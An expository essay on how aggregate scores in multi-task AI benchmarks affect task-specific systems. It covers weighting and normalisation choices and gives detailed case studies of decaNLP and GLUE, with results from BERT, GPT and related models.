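# Does a single overall score help or hinder task-specific systems in multi-task AI benchmarks?

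## What an overall score is and how it could affect task-specific systems

A multi-task benchmark is a fixed set of different tasks, each with its own data and metric, on which researchers compare AI systems. A language benchmark may contain translation, summarisation and question answering. Many of these benchmarks combine the results on all the tasks into one number, the overall score, and rank systems by it. The score makes it easy to see which system came first. It also determines how much an improvement on any one task counts towards the ranking, which matters to developers who work on only one task.

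Some benchmark designers required one model for all the tasks, some averaged the results of any system submitted, and some published no overall score. The systems people built under each rule are the main evidence on whether an overall score helps or hinders task-specific systems. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because large pre-trained models were spreading through the field in the same years and would probably have displaced many older systems under any scoring rule.

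### Benchmarks and the systems on them

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a simple benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. In its example, MNIST, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images that a system gets right, and the leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

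A multi-task benchmark includes several tasks, which usually have different metrics. Question answering often uses F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer. Translation often uses BLEU, which compares short sequences of words in the system's output with those in a human translation. Both range from 0 to 100, but a BLEU score of 35 can be good, while an F1 of 35 would be poor.

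Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. These are different from the weights in an average, discussed below. In pre-training, developers train one model on broad data, such as a large part of the public web, before choosing a use for it. Fine-tuning continues training a copy of the model on data from one task, so each task has its own copy. Multi-task training trains one set of weights on several tasks at once. Users of many recent models do none of this themselves and just describe the task in words.

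"Task-specific" can mean three things. A system may have an architecture designed for its task. It may instead share an architecture with other systems and differ only in its weights, the numbers inside the model, as two fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained model do. Or it may be able to do only one task, as a weather model cannot summarise a news story. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the third sense when it defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks, in contrast to specialisation for one function or domain.

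Fine-tuned models are hard to classify as either task-specific or general. The *Leaderboards documentation* from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, describes them as more specialised than pre-trained models and better at specific tasks. But much of a fine-tuned model's ability comes from the shared model it was built on. A leaderboard full of fine-tuned models can therefore seem well suited to task-specific systems even when hardly anyone designs an architecture for a single task.

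### How an average weighs its tasks

Most overall scores are weighted means. If a system scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ on n tasks, its overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. A macro-average gives every task the weight 1/n. In a composite index the publisher chooses the weights. Equal weights are often a default. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, quote the designers of the language benchmark SuperGLUE, who weighted its tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for doing anything else.

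Statisticians in economics and public policy faced the same problem earlier, when combining indicators into rankings of countries or universities. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that equal weighting does not mean "no weights". The ratio of two tasks' weights determines how many points on one task make up for losing a point on the other. With equal weights, a one-point gain on one task makes up for a one-point loss on the other, which is sensible only if a point means roughly the same on both.

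Equal weights do not ensure equal influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the others each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the average despite having only a third of the weight. Influence can still be unequal when all three have the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications remain uncorrelated with both, the average's squared correlation with either teaching or administration is nearly three times its squared correlation with publications. Similarly, in a benchmark with several similar tasks and one unusual one, the unusual task would have less influence on the overall score,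 which would put a system specialized for that task at a disadvantage.

Normalisation, the rescaling of task scores to a common range, is the usual remedy, but it can change the winner. In this invented example three systems take three tasks:

| System | Yes/no questions (accuracy) | Reading (F1) | Translation (BLEU) | Plain average | Average above chance | Min-max average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
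| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60.0 | **56.7** | 33.3 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 30 | **62.7** | 56.0 | 33.3 |
| C | 80 | 69 | 36 | 61.7 | 55.0 | **50.0** |

B ranks first on the plain average. Guessing earns 50 on yes/no questions, so a designer may prefer to rescale scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 100. This doubles every difference in the first column, leaves the other two columns unchanged, and puts A first. Min-max normalisation instead gives the worst system on each task 0 and the best 100. C's lead of six BLEU points then becomes a lead of 100 points, and C ranks first. One BLEU point adds 0.33 points to the plain average and 5.6 to the min-max average.

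Each of the three systems is the best at one task, and each rule ranks a different one first. The min-max result also depends on which other systems enter. If a fourth system scores 80 and 60 on the other two tasks but only 6 BLEU on translation, the range of translation scores widens. A and B then rise to 60.0 overall, while C stays at 50.0 and drops to third, even though its own task scores haven't changed.

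Hugging Face faced the same choice with its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available language models, and moved to scores above chance (InfoQ, 2024). Its announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, acknowledges that this in effect changes the weight of each test. In its example, one model scores 0 on a writing test and 52 on a two-option test, while another scores 10 and 40. The first model leads on raw averages, 26 to 25, but the second leads after the rescaling because 52 and 40 are both about what guessing gives.

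It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared the plain average over a set of image tasks with seven other ways of combining the results. The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.87, so more than 93 in every 100 pairs of models kept their order. The models were general image representations, so those that did well on one task probably did well on others too. The choice of rule has more effect on the ranking of systems that are very strong on one task and weak on several others. Designers can also discard the scores and combine the rankings of systems on each task, which *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls an ordinal method. This removes the problem of scale but creates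 other problems.

### What one task is worth

If the overall score is an equally weighted average of n tasks, a gain of g points on one task raises it by g/n points. With nine tasks, a nine-point gain on one task raises the overall score by one point, the same as a one-point gain on every task. A developer who can get a small general improvement from more data or a larger model is therefore rewarded as much as one who achieves a large improvement on a single task. A system that scores 100 on one of the nine tasks and zero on the rest gets an overall score of 11.1.

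*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a current leaderboard that gives equal weight to seven language tasks and two comparisons with human behaviour. Of the models it compares, the one with the highest average on the language tasks, 53.59, does not lead overall because its human-behaviour scores are weaker. The leading model scores 42.25 overall, 0.45 ahead of the best entry from another publisher. That margin equals about four points on one component, so one strong task could still decide first place. Under this scoring, it is much harder for a specialist starting from nothing to compete than for a developer who adds a specialised improvement to an already competitive general model.

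Grouping tasks also changes how much each one counts toward the overall score. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on production work, averages the tasks within each of six occupational domains and then averages the domains. Human resources has 11 tasks, and procurement and operations has 23, so each human-resources task counts about twice as much as each procurement and operations task.

### Four ways to hinder

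An overall score could hinder task-specific systems by ranking them unfairly or by leading people to build fewer of them. Once the purpose of the ranking is clear, score tables can largely show whether it is fair. Nobody observes how many task-specific systems people would have built without the score, so evidence of the second effect has to come from comparing benchmarks. A ranking meant to find a good all-round model may fairly place a translation system last and still draw effort away from translation.

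A benchmark can hinder task-specific systems most directly by excluding them. If it requires one set of weights for all nine of its tasks, nine separate systems cannot enter, however good each one is. The overall score does not cause this exclusion, since a designer could impose the same requirement and publish nine separate rankings instead.

A requirement to enter every task has a milder effect. The designer accepts any kind of system, but the overall score requires a result for every task, and a team with a translation system has a result for only one. The team can combine its system with other people's, submit poor results on the other tasks, or not enter.

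In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) examine how overall metrics rank methods with uneven results on TabArena, a benchmark of 27 methods on 51 datasets of spreadsheet-like data. They added an imaginary method that came sixth on every dataset, and it ranked first under two of the overall metrics. Another imaginary method came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the others, and it missed the top ten on four of the five main metrics. Last place is an extreme assumption, but some real methods are also uneven to a lesser degree. CatBoost, for example, is unmatched on certain datasets and fails on many. Tschalzev and colleagues accept that such metrics suit the choice of a robust default model, but they object that the metrics hide which models are irreplaceable on a particular dataset.

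The choice of tasks can make a task-specific system uncompetitive before any scores are averaged. *Modelling Latent Skills for Multitask Language Generation* (Cao and Yogatama, 2020) trained the same four model designs in two ways, separately on each dataset and jointly on all of them with some extra dialogue and paraphrase data. It evaluated them on six summarisation datasets and three question answering datasets, expressing each result as a percentage of the best one. On summarisation, the best separately trained design averaged 95.7 and the best jointly trained design 94.4. Over all nine datasets, the best jointly trained design averaged 95.6 and the best separately trained design 78.8.

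Adding three tasks turned the separately trained models' narrow win into a heavy defeat. Two of those tasks accounted for nearly all of the change, and no separately trained model scored above 26 on either. Differences in the amount of training data fit this pattern well. The best separately trained model won on all five datasets with more than 280,000 training examples and lost on all four with fewer than 170,000. So a benchmark with many small datasets will favour shared training even if it publishes no overall score.

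The last of the four effects is on attention. A task-specific system may be free to enter a benchmark, and may lead on its own task, while customers, funders and other researchers look only at the overall score. There is plenty of evidence that they do look at it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes technology executives telling shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a single number from 14,042 multiple-choice questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, though better models would presumably both rank higher and sell better even if buyers never saw a leaderboard. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, developers use both the individual scores and the aggregate on the Open LLM Leaderboard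 to choose models and judge their own progress. None of this evidence measures how many specialised projects people gave up or never started, and the effect on attention is the hardest of the four to establish.

### Ways to help

An overall score can also direct effort towards a neglected task. Suppose the best system scores 95 out of 100 on eight tasks and 40 on the ninth. The ninth task then accounts for 60 of the 100 points still to be gained, and a plain average gives each of those points the same weight as a point on any other task. A specialised method for the ninth task may therefore be the easiest way to move up the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) treats this tilt towards tasks with more room for improvement as a flaw of the plain average. It may be a flaw in a measure of quality, but it benefits a developer with a good idea for the hard task.

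A popular benchmark can bring an obscure task to the attention of people who would never have looked for its dataset. According to the OECD handbook, defenders of composite indicators make a similar argument, that a bottom line attracts media interest and then the attention of policymakers. Opponents prefer to leave a good set of indicators uncombined because they consider the weights arbitrary. A popular benchmark also lets a team with a one-task system compare its results with those of strong general models on the same data.

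Most of these benefits depend on separate task scores, which a benchmark can publish with or without an overall score. An overall score also lets a gain on one task count towards a system's general ranking, and it may attract more readers. A system that can enter only one task doesn't benefit from the general ranking, and it benefits from the extra readers only if some of them look at the individual task scores.

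## decaNLP: ten tasks, one required model and a summed score

In 2018, researchers at the software company Salesforce released the Natural Language Decathlon, or decaNLP, a benchmark of ten language tasks. A single model has to perform all ten, so a set of ten separate models cannot earn an overall score. The researchers also trained such a set and published its results for each task.

McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Natural Language Decathlon* that general language models cannot emerge while research concentrates on a single metric, dataset and task. They point to SQuAD, a popular dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer in SQuAD is a run of words from the paragraph, so the best systems predicted only where the answer started and ended, a method that fails when the answer does not appear in the text. In an interview Salesforce published at the launch,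 co-author Richard Socher complained that the traditional approach required a "hyper-customized architecture" for each task. He hoped decaNLP would spur research on general architectures, as the photograph collection ImageNet had spurred research in computer vision.

### Ten tasks as question answering

A model that handles ten tasks needs an indication of which one to perform. Earlier shared models usually had a separate output layer for each task, and the developer chose the layer. McCann and colleagues instead rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is the English text and the answer is the German. For sentiment analysis, the context is a film review and the question contains the two permitted labels, positive and negative. Natural language inference, which means deciding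 whether one statement follows from another, works similarly with three labels.

The other seven tasks are reading comprehension (on SQuAD), summarising news articles, semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom), relation extraction (for example, finding the illustrator of a book), tracking what a customer wants in a restaurant dialogue, turning questions into database queries, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Relation extraction is a zero-shot test, meaning that the kinds of relation in the test data do not occur in the training data.

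McCann and colleagues also built a model for the benchmark, the multitask question answering network (MQAN). It reads the question and the context, then writes the answer one word at a time. For each word, it can copy from the context, copy from the question or draw on a vocabulary of 50,000 common words. It learns which source to rely on during training. SQuAD answers come mostly from the context, sentiment labels from the question and German words from the vocabulary. No part of the network is specific to one task. In a later lecture on the project, *The Natural Language Decathlon*, Socher explains that the model was designed to work without being told which task it has been given.

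### Adding ten metrics

The decaScore is the sum of ten task scores, each from 0 to 100, so its maximum is 1,000. It ranks models in the same order as an unweighted average of the ten scores would. Five of the tasks use exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Three use versions of F1, translation uses BLEU, and summarisation uses ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary.

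McCann and colleagues write that adding the metrics avoids the issues of weighing them. Salesforce's blog post accompanying the paper, *The Natural Language Decathlon*, mentions the arbitrariness that the designers' own bias might introduce. This worry is reasonable, since designers who enter their own benchmark could choose weights that favour their model, and a plain sum leaves them less room to do so. But the OECD handbook's warning about equal weights also applies, because the sum counts one BLEU point as much as one percentage point of exact match.

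Score ranges differ widely between tasks. When McCann and colleagues trained four architectures separately on each task, scores ranged from 23.3 to 26.0 on translation, a spread of 2.7 points, and from 48.2 to 75.5 on SQuAD, a spread of 27.3 points. Random guessing on sentiment would score about 50 points, nearly twice the best of these translation scores. The pronoun task has only 82 validation questions, so one more correct answer adds 1.2 points to the decaScore, the same as a gain of 1.2 BLEU over the whole translation set.

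The overall score also depended on which metrics the designers chose. On database queries, they counted a query as correct only if its logical form matched the reference. An MQAN trained on this task alone scored 72.4 by that measure on the test set, but 80.4% of its queries returned the right result when run, so the other metric would have added eight points to the same model's score. The designers used a fairly small translation dataset to avoid skewing the challenge towards translation, but they made no similar adjustment for the low range of BLEU scores.

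### The missing total

The main results table in the paper compares models trained on one task with models trained on all ten. The best joint model trained on SQuAD alone for a while and then on everything. These are its validation scores beside those of ten separate MQANs, with the differences and the first total worked out from the published figures:

| Task (dataset) | Metric | Ten separate MQANs | One joint MQAN | Difference |
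|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | F1 | 75.5 | 74.3 | −1.2 |
| Translation (IWSLT) | BLEU | 25.5 | 13.7 | −11.8 |
| Summarisation (CNN/Daily Mail) | ROUGE | 24.0 | 24.6 | +0.6 |
| Language inference (MNLI) | Exact match | 72.8 | 69.2 | −3.6 |
| Sentiment (SST) | Exact match | 88.1 | 86.4 | −1.7 |
| Semantic roles (QA-SRL) | F1 | 75.2 | 77.6 | +2.4 |
| Relation extraction (QA-ZRE) | F1 | 15.6 | 34.7 | +19.1 |
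| Dialogue (WOZ) | Exact match | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.3 |
| Database queries (WikiSQL) | Exact match | 72.6 | 58.7 | −13.9 |
| Pronouns (MWSC) | Exact match | 52.4 | 48.4 | −4.0 |
| **Sum** | | **586.1** | **571.7** | **−14.4** |

The decaNLP paper prints a dash instead of 586.1, the total for the separately trained models. McCann and colleagues explain that such a total is "not well-defined without a mechanism for choosing between models". Socher's lecture shows the figure in brackets and acknowledges the gap.

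The objection behind the dash has some merit. Ten models cannot answer a question until something picks one of them, and the total of 586.1 holds only if that choice is always right. For several tasks, though, a small classifier could probably choose from the wording of the question, since a request for a German translation is worded very differently from a request for a sentiment label. Reading comprehension and relation extraction would be harder to tell apart because both ask ordinary questions about a passage. In many real uses no classifier is necessary, because the user already knows which task they need. The dash follows from the decision to test a model that has to identify the task itself. The separate models perform the tasks better overall, leading on seven of the ten.

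The summed score makes the joint model look closer than that. Its losses on seven tasks total 36.5 points and its gains on the other three total 22.1, of which relation extraction contributes 19.1. That gain is 7.3 points larger than the loss on translation, where the score fell by nearly half. Without relation extraction, the joint model would trail by 33.5 points instead of 14.4.

The joint model would come first if each of its scores were expressed as a percentage of the matching separate score and the ten percentages were averaged. The average is 104.6%, again because of relation extraction, which stands at 222%, while translation stands at 54%. The designers' choice to add the scores could therefore decide the winner.

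### Training for the total

The decaScore also influenced how McCann and colleagues trained their model, MQAN. Training on all ten tasks from the start gave a score of 16.1 on translation and 562.7 overall. Starting with SQuAD alone raised the total to 571.7 but lowered translation to 13.7. They preferred the second schedule, explaining that it "sacrificed performance on IWSLT but recovered the lost decaScore on other tasks".

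A third schedule began with SQuAD, translation, summarisation and language inference together. It raised translation to 19.0 and beat the preferred schedule on six of the ten tasks, but its total was only 557.2, mainly because database queries fell to 42.6. This is direct evidence of an overall score leading developers to accept worse results on one task, translation, although they had to choose a schedule somehow, and anyone who cared about database queries would have rejected this one too. The translation system was part of a shared model, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone stopped building separate ones.

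The same score later gave the team a reason to fix translation. According to Socher's lecture, they first added word representations from a pre-trained translation model, which raised the total for the ten separate models to 618.2 and the joint model's score to about 593. Including more tasks in the first phase of training brought the joint model to about 609, and showing it translation examples more often brought it to 616.8, only 1.4 points behind the separate models.

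By that stage the totals were almost level, at 618.2 and 616.8, but the separate models still led on eight tasks. The joint model's translation score had recovered to 21.4, compared with 28.2 for the separate model. Its score on relation extraction, 47.0 against 27.0, made up for most of its losses elsewhere. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that joint training no longer lowered scores much, which was true of reading comprehension but clearly not of translation.

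### The case for one model

McCann and colleagues had reasons to accept some loss of accuracy. A joint MQAN has the same number of trainable parameters as a single-task MQAN, so ten separate models need ten times as many. Worsham and Kalita's (2020) survey, *Multi-task learning for natural language processing in the 2020s*, lists MQAN at 29 million parameters, so ten would have about 290 million. Socher adds in his lecture that a single model is much simpler to put into production.

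The second argument is that training on ten tasks helps with an eleventh. McCann and colleagues took the joint model and trained it further on translating English to Czech and on finding names in text. On both tasks it learned faster and ended with better results than a model that started from random weights. On SNLI, a language inference dataset outside the benchmark, it reached 87% after further training, two points higher than a model with a random start. These comparisons show that training on the ten tasks is better than no prior training, but not that ten varied tasks prepare a model better than, say, a large amount of plain text.

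A joint model can also attempt some tasks without further training. MQAN reached 62% on SNLI this way, and about 82% and 81% on Amazon and Yelp reviews. Its accuracy dropped little when "happy" and "angry" replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question, because it had learned to copy a suitable label from the question. A separate sentiment model with two fixed outputs could also have classified the reviews, but it could not have adopted new labels from the question.

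The strongest result for specialisation came from the same architecture as the joint model. MQAN trained only on WikiSQL, the database-query dataset, scored 72.4 on the test set, beating the previous record of 71.7 held by a system designed for such queries. So a general architecture could beat a task-specific one, but it did so with task-specific weights. The joint model scored only 58.7 on the task in validation. Under the rules of decaNLP, the record-breaking model could not contribute to a decaScore.

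### What became of the benchmark

Few people seem to have competed on the decaScore. An early copy of the project's code page, *The Natural Language Decathlon*, shows a leaderboard with two entries, both the authors' own models. Worsham and Kalita compare eleven models from the following two years, and only MQAN has a decaScore, which was 609.0 by then. Eight of the others have a score on GLUE, a rival benchmark that allows a separate model for each task. *GLUE* (2018) describes decaNLP's goal as more ambitious but less immediately practical.

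The one-model rule probably discouraged entrants, but the choice of tasks may have mattered as much. BERT, the pre-trained model that dominated language research soon after decaNLP appeared, labels text and marks passages within it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) points out that such models are unsuitable for translation and summarisation, which require new text. A developer would therefore have had to rebuild BERT to enter all ten tasks, whatever the scoring rule. The same paper introduced T5, a pre-trained model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. It credited decaNLP with an earlier common format for many tasks, but dropped the requirement for a single model and allowed separate fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned separately for one task still consistently beat shared ones at that point, which Worsham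 and Kalita call the biggest challenge in the field.

Better pre-training later changed how separate models compared with a shared one on decaNLP's tasks. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, fine-tuned T5 on nine of the ten tasks, leaving out dialogue. Separate copies averaged 56.13, and one copy trained on all nine averaged 60.45. Translation fell only from 23.74 to 22.41. The entire gain came from three tasks: pronoun resolution rose by 20.2 points, relation extraction by 11.9 and semantic role labeling by 10.4, while the other six together fell by 3.7. The original pronoun task has just 80 training examples, so a shortage of data probably explains much of its improvement. With these models, the separate copies would have had a lower total than the shared copy even if decaNLP's rules had allowed them a total score.

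Researchers continued to use decaNLP's datasets after the competition ended. *Domain Incremental Lifelong Learning in an Open World* (2023), a study of models that learn tasks one after another, reused eight of them with a metric for each task, leaving out translation and pronoun resolution. Many later collections also left out translation. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) observes that even multilingual benchmarks typically do not include it.

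Models that follow written instructions have since achieved much of what decaNLP was meant to do. Mueller and colleagues describe decaNLP's questions as an early form of the method behind T5 and T0, a 2021 model that learned many tasks from plain-language descriptions. People now ask one chat model for a translation, a summary or a database query, and the same weights produce all three. Pre-training contributed more to this than the decaNLP team expected. In a lecture, Socher asked whether a single unsupervised task could "solve it all" and answered no, arguing that language requires supervision. Developers still add supervised training after pre-training, but predicting text has taken models much further than his answer suggests. The decaScore had little visible part in this progress, since the developers who adopted the common format did not compete on the total.

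## GLUE and SuperGLUE: an average open to every kind of system

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, came out in 2018, the same year as decaNLP, and attracted many more entrants. Its designers also wanted language systems that could do more than one task, but they set no rules for how teams built them. A team could enter one model or nine unrelated models, as long as it submitted answers for all nine tasks. The leaderboard showed every task score and ranked the entries by a macro-average of the nine.

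This left plenty of room for task-specific systems. By July 2019, though, the strongest entries started from large pre-trained models. The average may have contributed to this, but so may the choice of tasks and the quality of the new models.

### Five small datasets, five ninths of the score

All nine tasks use single English sentences or pairs of sentences. In CoLA, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. Three tasks involve judging how close two sentences are in meaning. MRPC uses news text, QQP uses questions from the website Quora, and STS-B uses a similarity scale from 1 to 5. MNLI and RTE test language inference. In QNLI, the system judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in WNLI, whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun.

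GLUE's training sets range from 393,000 examples for MNLI to 634 for WNLI. The five smallest, each with fewer than 10,000 examples, contain about 2% of the training data, but their tasks make up five ninths of the average score.

*GLUE* deliberately includes tasks with little training data to "favor and encourage models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks". A team could still train a separate model for each task with no pre-training or other outside knowledge, but the designers expected the small tasks to make this approach "uncompetitive".

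A team that trains a separate model for each task may do well on MNLI and QQP, which have hundreds of thousands of training examples. RTE has 2,500, and one of GLUE's own separately trained models got only 50.4% right there, about what guessing would give. The team therefore needs another source of knowledge. It could develop a special method for RTE, but a ten-point gain on that task would add only 1.1 points to the average. Pre-training a large model is much more expensive, but the same model can be the starting point for all nine tasks, and a ten-point gain on each would raise the average by ten points.

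Once somebody has released such a model, adapting it takes little computing time. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that their results could be reproduced from their pre-trained model in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU, a specialised processor. The team therefore has good reason to use a shared pre-trained model, although the rules never required one.

Small datasets favour systems that share knowledge across tasks, with or without an overall score, but the average increases these datasets' influence. The small RTE dataset counts as much as the much larger MNLI, so a team cannot make up for poor results on five small tasks by doing slightly better on four big ones.

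### Where the 3.5 points came from

GLUE's designers tested their expectation on a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The strongest version added attention, which compares the words of two sentences, and ELMo, a pre-trained language model that represents each word in its context. Nine copies of this version, each trained on one task, averaged 66.5. A single model trained on all nine tasks, with shared weights and a small classifier for each task, averaged 70.0.

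The table breaks down this difference. Where a task has two metrics, the score is their mean, as on the leaderboard.

| Task | Training examples | Trained separately | Trained jointly | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | 76.8 | 74.3 | −2.5 | −0.28 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | 76.3 | 73.7 | −2.6 | −0.29 |
| Finding answers (QNLI) | 105,000 | 76.7 | 79.8 | +3.1 | +0.34 |
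| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | 90.2 | 90.4 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 33.6 | −1.4 | −0.16 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 7,000 | 54.0 | 73.3 | +19.3 | +2.14 |
| News paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,700 | 74.5 | 81.2 | +6.7 | +0.74 |
| Inference (RTE) | 2,500 | 50.4 | 58.9 | +8.5 | +0.94 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **66.5** | **70.0** | **+3.5** | |

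Similarity scoring alone accounts for 2.1 points of joint training's 3.5-point lead. Joint training lowered scores on MNLI, QQP and CoLA. The separate models averaged slightly higher on the four large datasets (80.0 against 79.6) but much lower on the five small ones (55.8 against 62.4). Weighting each task by its number of training examples would put the separate models 1.5 points ahead overall. Few people would want that rule, since MNLI and QQP would determine almost all of the score, but it shows how much the result depends on counting small tasks equally.

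Even the gain on similarity may come more from a poor separate model than from sharing. The separately trained BiLSTM scored 54.0 on STS-B with attention and ELMo, but 64.4 with neither. Someone building a system only for similarity would have noticed this and left both out. The designers did not tune the separate models for each task because they wanted the two kinds of training to be comparable. They acknowledge that these models generally fall short of the best available for each task.

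GLUE's rules also allow a different design for every task. Choosing the best of the six separately trained designs on each task gives an average of 68.6, which cuts joint training's lead from 3.5 points to 1.5. This slightly favors the separate models, since the best designs are chosen by their test scores. But the joint model also had an advantage, because the designers used the macro-average to decide when to stop training it and which run to keep.

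The attention-plus-ELMo model also gained the most from joint training. Across all six designs, joint training scored higher than separate training four times, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and lower twice, by 0.1 and 1.1. GLUE also has a set of sentence pairs, written by experts to test particular features of language, that does not count towards the average. On this set, the strongest design scored 28 when trained separately and 22 when trained jointly. The baselines are good evidence that sharing helps when a task has little data, but much weaker evidence that joint training helps in general.

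### One starting point, nine copies

The first big improvement came from OpenAI's GPT. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it for each task. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, compared with the previous best of 68.9 from an earlier run of the joint BiLSTM.

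To measure what pre-training contributed, Radford and colleagues trained the same network on the tasks from scratch. Its average over eight tasks, excluding WNLI, fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Every score dropped, with STS-B falling most, from 82.0 to 30.9, MNLI by 6.1 points and QQP by 4.8. Joint training of the BiLSTM had lowered scores on MNLI and QQP, both large datasets, but pre-training raised them. Because pre-training improved the score on every task, the pre-trained network would have had a higher average under any weighting of the tasks.

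GPT did not solve the problem of small datasets. It scored 56.0 on RTE, below the 61.7 of a jointly trained BiLSTM. Radford and colleagues thought multi-task training would probably help GPT too, but they had not tried it.

BERT followed later in 2018. Devlin and colleagues report a GLUE score of 80.5, while *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists 80.2. BERT's larger version has 340 million parameters. For a GLUE task with two labels, the developers added an output layer with only about 2,000 parameters, so almost nothing in the architecture was specific to the task.

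Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each GLUE task, changing all of its parameters. The copies shared an architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but the finished entry was nine models with about three billion parameters in total. Under decaNLP's one-model rule, it could not have received an overall score.

A collection of older systems would have done surprisingly well under GLUE's rules. Devlin and colleagues list the best result on each task before GPT, drawn from GLUE's own baselines and from separate research on inference, sentiment, paraphrase and similarity. Without WNLI, these results average 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the joint BiLSTM and 75.1 for GPT. A team that combined these systems could have led the ranking before GPT arrived and finished only 1.1 points behind it afterwards. GPT scored lower than the older systems on four of the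 eight tasks.

BERT removed this possibility. Its larger version averaged 82.1 on the same measure and beat the best earlier result on every task. Size mattered most on tasks with little training data. The smaller version averaged 79.6, and two of these tasks, CoLA and RTE, account for about three fifths of the larger version's lead. Because the average gave small tasks so much weight, developers had an extra reason to build bigger models.

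*Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) introduced the next improvement, MT-DNN, which raised the score to 82.7. MT-DNN is BERT trained on all the GLUE tasks together, with a separate copy then fine-tuned for each task. RTE rose by 11.3 points, which accounts for more than half of the gain over BERT. RTE, CoLA, STS-B and MRPC together account for about nine tenths, while MNLI barely changed. The follow-up, *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), also found larger improvements on tasks with less training data and again ended with separate fine-tuning.

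Multi-task training had become a preparation for task-specific models, but *RoBERTa* (2019) showed that it was not essential even for that. The paper reports a GLUE score of 88.5 in July 2019, the highest up to then, for a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text and fine-tuned on one task at a time. The exceptions were three small tasks, MRPC, STS-B and RTE, for which fine-tuning started from the model already fine-tuned on MNLI. The entry combined the predictions of five to seven models per task, so the leading system on a benchmark for general language understanding contained at least 45 task-specific copies.

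In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1 by paying non-experts to do its nine tasks after practising on 20 examples of each. XLNet, another pre-trained model, had reached 88.4 by early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress.

Pre-training had made task-specific architectures largely unnecessary on GLUE, but these models still depended heavily on training data for each task. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its average fell from 80.5 to 68.5, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.7% to 61.8%.

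### Thirty-seven pronouns

For about a year, nobody made progress on WNLI, the smallest task. It comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. In "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

A system that always answers no gets 65.1% on the WNLI test set. Nangia and Bowman reported that no system on the leaderboard had done better as of May 2019, while their human annotators scored 95.9%. Many teams submitted "no" for every example. Devlin and colleagues called the dataset problematic and left it out of the average in their table.

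They had some reason to, because sentences from WNLI's training set reappear with the opposite answer in its development set (the examples developers use to check their progress). A model that memorises the training data therefore does far worse than chance, and one of GLUE's joint baselines got only 9.9% of the development examples right.

In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) worked around the shortage of data. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and had BERT estimate which noun was most likely to fill it. This alone gave 65.8%, hardly better than always answering no. Fine-tuning on about 1,300 similar pronoun problems raised the result to 71.9%. Training BERT first on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in which a program had blanked out a repeated noun raised it to 74.7%.

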